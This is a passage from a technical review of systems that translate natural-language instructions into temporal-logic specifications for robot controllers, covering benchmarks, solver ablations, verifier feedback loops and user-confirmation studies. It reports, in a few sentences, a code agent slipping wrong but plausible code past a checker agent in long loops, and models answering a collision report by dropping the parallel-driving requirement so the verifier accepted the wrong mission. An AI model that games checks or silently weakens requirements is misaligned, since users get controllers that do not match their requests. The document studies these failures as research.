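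It is harder to say whether the final scores are too high or too low. Nobody reviewed the sentences for which at least one model's translation matched the reference, and some of those are probably faulty too. On a faulty sentence, one model may match the reference by luck while the other four lose points for translating it correctly. Reviewing a random sample of sentences, regardless of the models' results, would have shown how many errors remain. These errors could explain the two-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the few-shot test, but not the 23-point gap between the best and worst models.

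For their training data, Schön and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that Claude Opus 5.5 could translate back into the original formula (7,488 of 7,780). This filter works for training, but in a test set it would remove the sentences that are hard for models to translate.

### Why VLTL-Bench reported 95 to 100%

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), who created VLTL-Bench, reported accuracies of about 95% to 100% in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*. The models that Bayat and colleagues tried on the same formulas got only 62% to 76%.

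Most of this gap seems to come from training. The high figures belong to NL2TL, which uses T5, a small model that the researchers trained on this kind of data. A program made VLTL-Bench's thousands of sentences by filling 43 templates with different actions and objects, so after training, T5 only had to recognise familiar sentence patterns. General-purpose models working from a prompt did worse in the same test. GPT-4.1-mini scored 88% to 92% on the three new datasets with prompts from nl2spec, a tool that Cosler and colleagues published in 2023, and about 40% with prompts from another tool, NL2LTL.

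Chance could explain some of the remaining difference between roughly 90% and 62–76%. Every VLTL-Bench score in the table above is a multiple of 1/42, so Bayat and colleagues evidently tested each of the 42 distinct formulas once, and one formula changes a score by 2.4 points. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked third in the zero-shot test with 29 correct and first in the few-shot test with 32. If we treat the formulas as a random sample, the 95% interval for 29 out of 42 is about 54% to 81%.

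The reference formulas may explain some of the rest. In one VLTL-Bench sentence, if a rescue robot delivers aid now and requests assistance next, it must stay away from a gas leak in the step after that. The reference formula begins with "always", which makes this a standing rule, although nothing in the sentence requires it. T5 can learn this convention from the training data, but a prompted model has to guess. One worked example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt translates an "if" sentence with no outer "always", so a model that followed it would be marked wrong on the VLTL-Bench sentence.

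These tests also replace the names of places and objects with placeholders. A real robot has to work out what the words refer to, a step researchers call grounding. In one warehouse sentence, "the long chair" refers to the object the robot's map lists as a bench. When English and colleagues combined the best components for each step, accuracy with NL2TL fell to 54.4% for search and rescue, 60.1% for traffic lights and 46.2% for the warehouse.

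Even these figures look too high. In a separate grounding test, no model matched every phrase to the right object in more than 13% of warehouse instructions, so it's hard to see how 46.2% of the final formulas could be right. The end-to-end scores are also almost identical to those from a looser test, which a formula passes if it is true of one sample run and false of another.

### From a sentence to a controller

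Bayat and colleagues also tested grounded instructions. They replaced the placeholders with coloured regions on a robot vehicle's map and discarded formulas that the map made impossible to satisfy, such as "eventually (blue and green)" for two regions that don't overlap. GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote the sentences as instructions to a robot. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37% of these instructions correctly.

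The Dionysos solver found a controller for 97.27% of the correct translations that it supported, and all of those controllers satisfied their formulas. The soundness theorem guarantees that any controller the solver finds will satisfy its formula, even if the formula is a wrong translation.

The 48.37% translation accuracy matters most to a user. Out of 100 instructions, about 48 get the right formula, and at most 47 end in a controller that follows the instruction. The second number is lower if the solver can't handle some of the correct formulas, and the paper doesn't report how many formulas had to be excluded. The other 52 instructions get a wrong formula, and the solver may well produce a controller that provably satisfies it. If wrong formulas yield controllers as often as right ones, getting a controller is no evidence that the translation was correct. Bayat and colleagues leave the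 effect of translation errors on the controllers to future work.

Few people would give a robot instructions like these. In one example from the rewriting prompt, if the robot is in the green region, it must always stay in the yellow one. The formula for this sentence is "green implies always yellow", where the green condition applies only at the first step. Most people would read the sentence as a rule for the whole run, but a model that translates it that way gets no credit.

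Newer models do better. Schön and colleagues used their own prompt and 1,992 of the coloured-region instructions, covering 249 formulas. Claude Opus 5.5 translated 74.0% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 73.3%. Better models may account for only part of the rise from 48%, because the prompt and the selection of formulas also changed. On 599 commands for a mine rover, which resemble what an operator might type, the same models scored 97.2% and 96.2%. This is much closer to practical use, but even the better result means that about one command in 36 gets the wrong formula.

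### Restricting what the model can write

One remedy is to prevent the model from writing anything that isn't a valid formula. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GraFT that does this as it writes each symbol. At each step, a parser finds which symbols the grammar allows next, and the program sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. The model then chooses among at most 20 symbols instead of about 32,000.

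GraFT applies the same restriction in training. If z(v) is the model's score for symbol v, and y is the correct symbol, the training loss at one step is

−log [ exp z(y) / Σ exp z(v) ],

where the sum normally covers the whole vocabulary. Summing over the allowed symbols alone makes the denominator smaller, so the loss can only fall or stay the same. The model no longer has to learn to avoid symbols that the grammar rules out.

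After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT scored 99.1% to 99.9% on three older datasets, while NL2TL's best scores were 90.0% to 98.2%. The paper also reports an average gain of 14.06% outside the training domain, but this is misleading because six of the nine scores in the average are for datasets on which the models had trained. GraFT's three scores on new data were 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2%, an average gain of about nine points over NL2TL. The grammar may not account for all of GraFT's improvement, because GraFT also uses a different model to find the propositions in the sentence.

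A grammar can't detect a wrong meaning, since "eventually shelf" is as grammatical as "never shelf". The same goes for the classifier that Schön and colleagues published in November 2026. It can be right only if the answers to its fixed questions can express the intended formula:

accuracy = P(expressible) × P(correct, given expressible).

The test used 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and moves objects. The questions could express 99.4% of the reference formulas, but the classifier got only 80.0% right, so nearly all its errors were valid formulas with the wrong meaning. The best of five small language models that the researchers fine-tuned got 80.1% right, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.0%.

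The classifier has a clearer advantage over the small models on the mine-rover commands, where it scored 95.4% and the best small model scored 83.6%. It takes about 0.06 seconds per command on a laptop and 1.3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. No fixed list of questions is enough for nested formulas, so a second version of the classifier builds them level by level. This version scored 66.3% on the coloured-region instructions, compared with 52.2% for the best small model.

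### Asking for help when unsure

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect doubtful translations. It also builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time, but it asks the language model for each piece several times and uses how often each answer comes up as a rough measure of the model's confidence.

Language models are often confidently wrong, so the system calibrates this measure with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Using tasks whose formulas are known, it finds how often the correct answer usually appears among the model's responses. It then sets a cut-off and keeps every answer that passes it. If one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, a second language model goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps the answers that both models support. The user chooses only if more than one answer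 still remains.

The first symbol of the formula for the warehouse request might be "always" or "not". The "always" formula forbids touching a shelf at any time, while the other is "not shelf until dock". A system that kept both formulas would have to ask the worker which one they meant.

The system guarantees that the formula is equivalent to the task with probability at least 1 − α, where the user sets α in advance. In experiments, it reached success rates of 99% with a user-intervention rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

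However, the probability is an average over tasks, and it holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. If a warehouse calibrates the method on short delivery requests, the guarantee doesn't cover long conditional ones. The method also relies on the user to choose correctly when asked, and to stop the translation if none of the options is right.

*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) also uses a calibrated cut-off, but applies it to finished formulas. It translates the formula back into English, and a second language model scores how well the result matches the original request. In one example, the second model gave the time constraints 40 out of 100, and the system withheld the formula. Nobody has to choose an operator, but the decision depends on a language model's judgement.

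### Letting the user confirm the meaning

Only the user knows what the request meant, so several systems ask the user to approve the translation. In nl2spec, the user can edit the short English phrases that correspond to parts of the formula. The VLTL-Bench comparison left this feature out, so its nl2spec scores measure only the automatic part of the tool.

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, argue that working with fragments still requires users to think about logical structure. Their system shows the user a complete English restatement of an STL formula. In one example, a user asks for a projector room's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula uses "eventually" instead of "always", so the restatement describes the blind as closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The user objects that one instant isn't enough, and the second formula is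 correct.

On 500 expert-written requirements, such corrections raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. When Ye and Yin replaced the corrections with a bare instruction to try again, most of the gain disappeared, so the content of the corrections mattered. Corrections help only if the model can use them. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 17.6% to 48.0%, but one with half a billion improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%.

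Translating a formula into English is much easier than the reverse, because every threshold and time limit is explicit in the formula. The English restatements agreed with expert judgements in 99.5% of cases. Ye and Yin acknowledge that a user's acceptance of a restatement doesn't prove that the formula matches the request.

### How well people check specifications

Greenman and colleagues began their study after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and nobody pointed it out, although some of the audience knew the logic. They then tested students in a logic course and 29 researchers with experience of LTL. When translating English into LTL, the students got 47% of answers wrong and the researchers 28%. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". Translating LTL into English was easier, with error rates of 23% to 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

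This supports the idea of keeping formulas away from users, but people can also make mistakes when reading. About half the students in one round thought that "p until q" could hold even if q never happened. Someone with this misconception would think that "not shelf until dock" lets the robot wait in the aisle forever.

The most discouraging evidence comes from Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*. They showed 62 people a series of starting positions in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL specification for one team. Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

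The participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Writing the specification out in English did not significantly improve accuracy, though participants preferred it to formulas.

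The participants had a harder task than approving a restatement, because they had to imagine every plan that a specification allows, whereas a user of Ye and Yin's system only compares a sentence with their own request. The 45% therefore doesn't predict how often a warehouse worker would miss a wrong formula. But confirmation matters most when a specification permits an accident, and people did worst on those specifications in this experiment. The confirmation step in Bayat and colleagues' system hasn't been tested this way, and it relies on the same grammatical rules that produced the benchmark's stiff sentences.

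Better displays might help people check whether a formula says what they meant. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses explanations that link each part of a formula to part of the request, and a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs and letting them choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

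*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) follows a similar approach for a version of LTL with finite runs. The user labels example runs as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, without ever reading a formula. For example, the worker in the warehouse could watch a simulated robot reach the dock and then back into a shelf. If the worker objects, "not shelf until dock" is the wrong formula. The equivalence check can find such examples automatically, because whenever two formulas differ in meaning, it returns a run that satisfies only one of them.

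## Ablation experiments: the model writes the specification, a solver finds the controller

A translation test shows whether the language model wrote the right formula, but not whether it needed a solver, since a capable model might plan a safe route by itself. Researchers test this by running the same tasks with and without the solver, then adding or removing other components. For reach-avoid tasks, the most direct such experiment is a 2025 study by Bayat and colleagues, who reported that their system raised the success rate from 20% to 80%.

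### A code agent and a checker agent

The vehicle, taken from Reissig and colleagues' maze, is controlled through its rear-wheel speed and steering angle. Its equations of motion never change, so for each task the language model only has to supply the room, the starting point, the targets and the obstacles.

One copy of GPT-4o, the code agent, reads a description and writes these as a few lines of code. In one example from its prompt, the room measures 8 by 5 units and has four rectangular obstacles. The vehicle must go from (0.6, 4.6) to (7, 2.5) and then to (1, 0.5). One obstacle has corners at (2, 2.4), (6, 2.4), (6, 3) and (2, 3), so the code agent should write its range as 2.0 to 6.0 along the first axis and 2.4 to 3.0 along the second.

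This is close to copying, but other descriptions take more work. The same obstacle might appear as a rectangle centred on (4, 2.7) with sides of 4 and 0.6, so the agent has to calculate the edges. A maze may come as a list of corner points that the agent must split into rectangles. Some tasks also require the vehicle to stay at least 1 unit from every obstacle. The agent presumably has to enlarge every rectangle to do this, since the example code has no separate line for clearance.

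A second copy of GPT-4o, the checker agent, compares the code with the description. It replies "True" if it finds no mistakes. Otherwise, it explains the mistakes and the code agent tries again. If the code is still wrong after two rounds, the system stops and sends the checker's objections to the user.

Bayat and colleagues chose this low limit because, in longer loops, the code agent sometimes got past the checker with code that was wrong but looked valid. They describe this as learning, but repeated checking alone may explain it. The code agent revises until the checker stops objecting, which happens either when the code is right or when the checker misses an error. Suppose the checker misses one wrong program in ten and the code agent never gets the code right. The chance that a wrong program gets through is then 10% after one check, 19% after two and 65% after ten. A sound verifier doesn't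 have this problem, however long the loop.

### What the 20% and 80% count

The test set had 20 environments, including streets with buildings and warehouses with shelves. The researchers described each task by hand and then paraphrased the description three times, changing the wording and the way it specified the obstacles. This gave 60 statements, which they used to test three strategies:

| Strategy | Statements correct (of 60) | Problems solved on at least one paraphrase (of 20) | Problems solved on all three paraphrases (of 20) |
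|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 7 (12%) | 4 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| Code agent and solver | 34 (57%) | 14 (70%) | 9 (45%) |
| Code agent, checker agent and solver | 39 (65%) | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |

The published 20% and 80% come from the middle column, where a problem counts as solved if any of its three paraphrases led to a correct result. Bayat and colleagues' May 2025 draft gives the same counts, but its abstract has no percentages.

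A warehouse worker who types one request gets one attempt, so for that worker the success rate rises from 12% to 65%. For a company that wants the system to work however its staff phrase a request, the relevant rate rises from 0% to 50%. The improvement is large on all three counts (60, 53 and 50 percentage points), but the remaining failure rate ranges from 20% to 50%. The "at least one" count is a poor fit for practical use because the system can't reliably tell which of three answers is right.

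According to the table, the full system solved ten problems on all three paraphrases, which accounts for 30 of its 39 correct statements. The other nine belong to six problems, so it must have solved three of those on two paraphrases and three on one. It never solved the remaining four. If every statement had an independent 65% chance of success, we would expect the system to solve five or six problems every time and to miss about one entirely. Some rooms therefore seem to be hard however one describes them, and 60 statements about 20 rooms provide less evidence than 60 separate problems would.

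Twenty problems is a small sample. If we treat them as a random sample of possible tasks, the 95% interval is about 8% to 42% for 4 out of 20 and 58% to 92% for 16 out of 20. The difference between the two results is too large to explain by chance, but the full system might well solve 12 or 18 of another 20 rooms.

### Where the gain comes from

The full system got 32 more statements right than GPT-4o alone. Switching to the code agent and solver accounts for 27 of them, and adding the checker accounts for the other 5.

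However, the switch changed several things at once. GPT-4o no longer had to find a route, and its prompt included worked examples tailored to its new job. The test for success also changed, from producing a trajectory that reached the targets without hitting anything to writing a few lines of code that matched the description. Bayat and colleagues print the prompts for both agents but not the one for GPT-4o alone, so it is unclear what help GPT-4o had when working alone, or whether its trajectories had to respect the vehicle's turning circle.

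GPT-4o misread 26 of the 60 descriptions when it served as the code agent. If it also misread 26 in the direct baseline, where it worked alone, it understood 34 and found a valid route for seven of those, or about one in five. This rough estimate suggests that GPT-4o was mediocre at reading the descriptions and much worse at planning, which the solver took over.

This also means the 65% measures how well GPT-4o extracted specifications. Once the code is right, the soundness theorem applies to the controller, so the 65% is best compared with the translation scores in the previous section. The required code was so short and rigid that GPT-4o made no syntax errors in any of the 60 statements, and every failure was a mistake about meaning.

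The strategies also differ in what they produce, which the success rates don't measure. GPT-4o alone gives one path, which may be useless if the vehicle drifts off it, while the solver gives a feedback controller that picks a suitable input for any cell in the winning set.

### What the checker agent adds

The checker raised the number of correct statements from 34 to 39, a gain of eight percentage points. If we treat the statements as independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −9 to 26 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

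Both strategies used the same 60 statements, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but it requires knowing which statements changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In the best case for the checker, five went from wrong to right and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, five changes would all go the same way about one time in 16, so even this best case is only suggestive.

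The checker is more useful for blocking wrong programs. Without it, all 26 wrong programs went to the solver. With it, 21 statements still failed to produce correct code, but Bayat and colleagues write that the checker prevented incorrect implementations "except for a few cases". If "a few" means three, 39 of the 42 programs that ran were correct (93%), compared with 57% without the checker. If it means five, the figure is 89%. Either way, users have much more reason to trust a program that runs, but more than a quarter of requests end with an error message.

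The study doesn't show how often the checker raises false alarms, because none of its four result categories covers correct code that the checker rejected.

The approach "lacks formal guarantees", as the paper's conclusion says, although the abstract describes the system as maintaining safety guarantees "through automated validation". Both agents are the same model, so if one misreads a phrase, the other may well misread it too.

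Showing the user a drawing of the extracted map before synthesis is a simpler safeguard that might catch many of these errors, though this study did not test it. Bayat and colleagues plot one case in which the code agent misplaced the obstacles, and the mismatch with the real ones is visible. A user who knows the room could spot a misplaced shelf in the same way.

### AutoTAMP: an earlier and larger ablation

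In *AutoTAMP*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with more baselines and many more test cases, but they used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. AutoTAMP translates an instruction into STL and passes the formula to a planner, which searches for timed waypoints that satisfy it. A rule-based program checks the formula for syntax errors and returns them to the language model for up to five rounds. After the planner finds a route, the model reads the sequence of places and times, judges whether it fits the instruction, and may revise the formula up to three times.

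In the simplest baseline, the language model wrote the waypoints itself and had up to five chances to correct violations. In other baselines, the model chose the order of the sub-tasks, such as which room to visit first, and AutoTAMP's own planner planned the motion for each one. The comparison is fair because the methods differ mainly in what the language model has to do. Fixed programs checked the final trajectories, so the scores cover the whole process from instruction to trajectory.

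The tests used six scenarios. In the two HouseWorld scenarios, a robot visits rooms in a house, and only HouseWorld2 has a strict time limit. In Chip's Challenge, the robot has to collect keys before it can pass through locked doors. The last three involve several robots with little time and little space. With GPT-4, the success rates were:

| Method | HouseWorld1 | HouseWorld2 | Chip's Challenge | Overcooked | Rover | Wall |
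|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes waypoints | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Model orders sub-tasks | 90% | 45% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 47% |
| Model orders sub-tasks, with feedback | 92% | 49% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Model translates, no corrections | 43.5% | 42% | 42.7% | 85% | 46% | 95% |
| Model translates, syntax corrections | 59.5% | 59% | 70% | 94% | 67% | 95% |
| Full AutoTAMP | 82.5% | 82% | 87.7% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

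In HouseWorld1, the full system scores almost ten points lower than the simpler method. The house has a direct route between any two positions and the time limit is soft, so almost any sensible order of rooms works, and translating the instruction into STL only adds a chance of error. With a strict time limit, the score for ordering sub-tasks with feedback falls from 92% to 49%, while AutoTAMP's barely changes. In Chip's Challenge, where the robot has to plan its trips for keys around the doors it will meet later, the simpler methods never succeed.

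How much a solver helps therefore depends on how tightly the constraints interact. The results from the 20 rooms in the 2025 study don't show this, because Bayat and colleagues don't break them down by difficulty. In an almost empty room, GPT-4o alone might have done at least as well as the full system.

Having the model check the plan helped more in AutoTAMP than the checker agent did in the 2025 study. In HouseWorld1, it raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82.5%, a gain of 46 of the 200 test cases. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the 200 cases derive from only ten original instructions. The check may have helped more because the plan was easier to read. A list that puts the robot on the road at time 0, in the red kitchen at 0.5 and in the blue restroom at 1.2 is easy to compare with an instruction about rooms, whereas the checker agent had to compare columns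 of coordinates.

This kind of check suits AutoTAMP because its robot will follow the one plan the model has just read. A feedback controller covers thousands of starting cells and allows for disturbances, so no single plan represents it. The model could read a few sample runs, but a wrong specification might cause failures only in runs it didn't read.

Chen and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 as the translator with a version of NL2TL trained on 30,000 examples, while keeping the error correction. Success rates changed by less than two percentage points in each of the five scenarios. With error correction, the specially trained translator had almost no advantage over GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt.

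### Planning the route without a solver

Both studies found that language models were poor at producing trajectories directly. A University of Illinois project, which Mitra describes in *LLMs for Robotics and Autonomy*, examined this more closely. It studied reach-avoid planning, in which a moving agent such as a car must reach a goal from all possible starting conditions while avoiding obstacles.

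The project's published experiment used an easier version of the task. Wu and Mitra (2024), in *Can LLMs plan paths with extra hints from solvers?*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flat maps with four-sided obstacles. The models had to list points that, joined by straight lines, led from the start to the goal without touching an obstacle. The task did not include vehicle dynamics, so a correct path could have corners too sharp for any car. An SMT solver checked every segment against every obstacle, so every path counted as a success was verified to avoid the obstacles on the map.

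With one prompt and no further help, the models almost never produced a correct path. This agrees with the 7 out of 60 for GPT-4o in the 2025 study. Wu and Mitra then let the solver report whether the path began and ended in the right places and which segments hit obstacles. On random maps, with at most five rounds of these reports and 20 maps for each number of obstacles, the success rates were:

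| Obstacles | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 15% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% | 15% |

Five obstacles is not many. The example room in Bayat and colleagues' prompt has four, though the arrangements differ.

On ten maps from earlier planning research, the models had up to 20 rounds. They all solved the three easiest maps every time. The hardest map requires a path of about 25 segments with some backtracking, and only Claude solved it, once in ten attempts. Gemini and Claude tended to move parallel to the axes and struggled on a map that needs one diagonal segment. GPT-4o solved that map every time but often drove straight through obstacles on other maps.

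More information didn't always help. When Wu and Mitra also gave Claude suggested points in free space and the longest correct part of the previous path, its success rate rose from 40% to 90% on one map and fell from 80% to 20% on another. On the hardest map, which Claude had solved once before, its paths went straight through the obstacles toward the suggested points, and it never succeeded. Pictures of the map made no consistent difference.

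The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker than it looks. After training on 200 solved maps, GPT-4o improved from 50% to 100% on one of the ten standard maps and from 0% to 30% on another. But 14 of the 15 figures reported for the fine-tuned model on random maps, including the average numbers of rounds and path lengths, are identical to Gemini's in the test with pictures. This looks like a copying error, so it is safer to ignore the random-map results. The project's poster, *Can LLMs plan paths with correct hints?* (Mitra and Wu, 2024), is more cautious than the paper and says that fine-tuning "helped marginally".

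The solutions used for that training came from FACTEST, a conventional planning tool. So in 2024, a specialised program could produce correct paths for the same kind of problem that the language models found hard.

### Comparisons that are still missing

The 2025 study compares three strategies but could easily have added a fourth, in which an engineer writes the 20 specifications by hand and gives them to Dionysos. If the solver then found a controller for all 20, every failure of the full system would be due to the language model. If it found only 18, the full system's 16 successes should be compared with 18 instead of 20.

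This comparison would also show whether the tasks need a language model. In the example from the prompt, the user already supplies every coordinate. Someone who can type sixteen pairs of numbers into a sentence can probably type them into a form, where the language model can't misread them. The language model is more useful when the user names places on a map the system already has, as in Bayat and colleagues' 2026 system.

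Another missing strategy is a language model that can write and run its own planning code instead of doing the calculations in text. *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (2025) compares models that answer in words, answer with code, or have a code interpreter, on seven tasks that include finding paths for racing cars and drones. *M³P-R1* (2026) trains a model to write code that sets up a motion-planning task as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a solver then finds the path. The paper compares this system with prompted GPT-5.2 and with planners that refine waypoints proposed by a language model. It also records separately whether the code calls the right functions and whether it runs, which helps locate failures.

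Each count in the 2025 study also seems to come from a single run, although GPT-4o can give different answers to the same prompt. Bayat and colleagues expect repeated runs to change the results little, partly because both agent-based strategies were robust on more than 60% of problems. Those percentages are 9 out of 14 and 10 out of 16, so they leave out the problems that a strategy never solved. Out of all 20 problems, they are 45% and 50%. Adding the checker lowers the published robustness figure from 64.3% to 62.5%, although the system solved one more problem on all three paraphrases. Agreement between three wordings in one run doesn't show how much the total would change in a second run.

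The largest gap is the age of the models. Direct planning improved quickly even before 2026. On *GameTraversalBenchmark*, where a model must reach a series of objectives on two-dimensional game maps, GPT-4-Turbo had a combined score of 44.97%, while o1, an early reasoning model, scored 67.84%. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) tested nine models on planning problems with discrete actions, and the best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 63.4%. Neither test involves a vehicle with continuous motion, and the models in both are now old. Bayat and colleagues used newer models in their 2026 study but did not repeat the direct baseline.

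So the 20% describes GPT-4o without tools, and we shouldn't use it to predict how a current model would do. A model from late 2026 with a code interpreter could probably write a search program that finds a route through most of these 20 rooms. If so, the gap between the model's success rate and the full system's would shrink or disappear. The solver would still provide a proof covering every cell in the winning set and every disturbance within the stated bound. To measure the value of that proof, researchers would have to start the vehicle from many positions, push it off course, and count how often each strategy still reaches the target safely.

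## Feedback experiments: a verifier rejects and corrects the model's plans

Engineers can have the language model do the planning instead of a solver, and use a verifier to reject any plan that breaks the specification. The verifier can also report what went wrong so that the model can revise the plan. Wu and Mitra's path-planning tests worked this way. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues used the name LLM-Modulo for the general scheme, in which a language model proposes plans and a set of sound "critics" checks them and sends back objections.

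### One plan in three rounds

Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a crate to a dock behind a closed shutter. The robot can drive through only if the shutter is open, and it needs an empty gripper to open the shutter. The language model proposes a plan in which the robot picks up the crate, drives to the dock, and puts the crate down.

The plan becomes a graph of states, or transition system, as in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. A counter makes the actions happen in order, and an action whose preconditions don't hold leaves the state unchanged. For the specification "eventually crate at dock", a model checker would return this run:

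| After this action | Robot | Crate | Shutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | in the aisle | on the aisle floor | closed |
| Pick up the crate | in the aisle | in the gripper | closed |
| Drive to the dock | in the aisle | in the gripper | closed |
| Put the crate down | in the aisle | on the aisle floor | closed |

The last state repeats forever, so the crate never reaches the dock. A program turns this counterexample into a prompt with an explanation that the second action had no effect because the shutter was closed. The model adds a step, so the new plan is to pick up the crate, open the shutter, drive to the dock, and put the crate down. The checker rejects this plan too, because the robot can't open the shutter while it holds the crate. After a report of this error, the model moves "open the shutter" to the start of the plan, and the plan passes.

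### When the language model writes the transition system

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* tested the checking half of this loop on PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems and proposed plans described in English. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each received one worked example, then wrote a transition system and an LTL formula for each plan. NuSMV then checked whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the same models judged the plans directly. The last row below combines the first two.

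| | GPT-4o with NuSMV | GPT-4o alone | GPT-5 with NuSMV | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with no verdict ("unknown") | 34.61% | 0% | 6.87% | 0% |
| Accuracy on plans with a verdict | 52.06% | 80.37% | 95.89% | 99.59% |
| Correct verdicts out of all plans | 34.0% | 80.37% | 89.3% | 99.59% |

A plan counts as "unknown" if NuSMV can't read what the language model wrote. The paper leaves these plans out of its accuracy scores. This is reasonable for deciding how far to trust a verdict, but the scores don't show how often a user gets no verdict. Including the unknowns lowers GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV from about 96% to 89%.

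Even when GPT-4o produced verdicts, they were almost useless. The published precision and recall imply that about 56% of the plans with a verdict were valid, compared with only 59% of those that NuSMV approved. NuSMV is a sound model checker, but it was checking the wrong transition systems. With GPT-5, over 99% of the approved plans were valid, and most of the errors were rejections of good plans. In a repair loop, those errors would add an unnecessary round but not cause an accident.

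Both language models did better without NuSMV, so the formal step only added errors on these problems. Formal checking makes more sense when the transition system comes from a source more reliable than the language model.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed list of actions with their preconditions and effects, written in the planning language PDDL. VAL, an established program, checks each plan and reports the first action that fails and its unmet precondition. One test used Mystery Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles whose actions have misleading names. Language models that planned directly solved none of them. EvoPlan solved 74% with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and all of them with Gemma 4 31B.

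EvoPlan keeps a population of candidate plans and has the language model edit the promising ones. With the same language model, budget and validator, a simple loop that repaired one plan solved more of the Mystery puzzles (88%) than the population search did (82% and 74%). But on the 67 puzzles that both methods solved, the population search found shorter plans, with an average of 1.25 unnecessary actions compared with 2.24 for the simple loop.

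Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solves every puzzle whose goal uses the same vocabulary as the actions. EvoPlan does better when the vocabularies differ, such as when the goal contains "heated" and the matching action is "toast". A single call to the language model produces a mapping between the two vocabularies. Fast Downward could presumably use the same mapping, so this result supports using a language model as a translator more than as a planner.

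For robots, EvoPlan also checks each action's path against an STL constraint, and plans again if the path violates it. The researchers learned the constraint from recordings of acceptable driving, such as people steering robots along pavements. One clause requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres. This check guarantees only that the path satisfies the learned constraint, which may leave out rules that people would consider obvious.

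### Repairs that drop part of the request

A plan can be logically correct but physically impossible. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two trucks and a robotic arm. The trucks must drive to their destinations at the same time, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least 1 metre apart. The arm then unloads truck 1 before truck 2. Truck 1 drives from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and truck 2 from (0, 10) to (10, 0), in metres, both at 1 metre per second.

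The language model writes a plan and a set of STL rules. Its first plan has the arm unloading while the trucks are still driving, although one of the rules requires truck 1 to arrive first. An algorithm finds this contradiction without simulating any motion. It works out which events must precede which others, then marks each rule true, false or unknown. Dai and colleagues prove that the algorithm marks a rule false only if every timing the plan allows would break that rule.

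After the model puts the driving before the unloading, the plan goes to a control-synthesis tool. Both trucks drive in straight lines and meet at (5, 5) after about 7 seconds. The tool reports the broken distance rule and the two driving tasks involved. The model then sends truck 2 on a 37-metre detour, which misses the deadline. On the next attempt, truck 1 goes via (10, 0) and truck 2 via (0, 0). The trucks use the same stretch of road at different times and never come closer than about 7 metres. Each route is exactly 20 metres, so neither truck can slow down at the corner and still meet the deadline.

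In some runs, the language models responded to a collision report by sending one truck after the other. This is an easier way to avoid a collision, but it drops the requirement to drive in parallel. The synthesis tool found a controller for the revised plan and reported no problems.

With GPT-5, the tool found a working controller in 128 of 140 runs (91.4%), but only 123 (87.9%) satisfied the original request. The other five carried out the wrong mission, and more rounds of feedback wouldn't help because the verifier had already accepted the result. This can happen when the model is allowed to revise the requirements along with the plan. A user could confirm the formulas once, as in Bayat and colleagues' 2026 system, and the program could then prevent the model from changing them.

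### Feedback for the user

In everyday planning, often only the user knows the rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users state them in English for tasks such as cooking a dinner or escorting people through a hospital. GPT-4 writes a plan and translates the plan and the rules for PRISM, a model checker that can also handle probabilities. The user confirms an English version of each rule. If PRISM finds that the plan breaks a rule, the program sends that rule back to GPT-4, which gets up to three attempts in total.

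Users can also relax a rule with a slider. PRISM then checks a random sample of the rules, and a relaxed rule is less likely to be in the sample. One participant, apparently as a compromise, chose 70% for the rule that nobody may travel without an escort. PRISM might then not check that rule, so a plan could break it.

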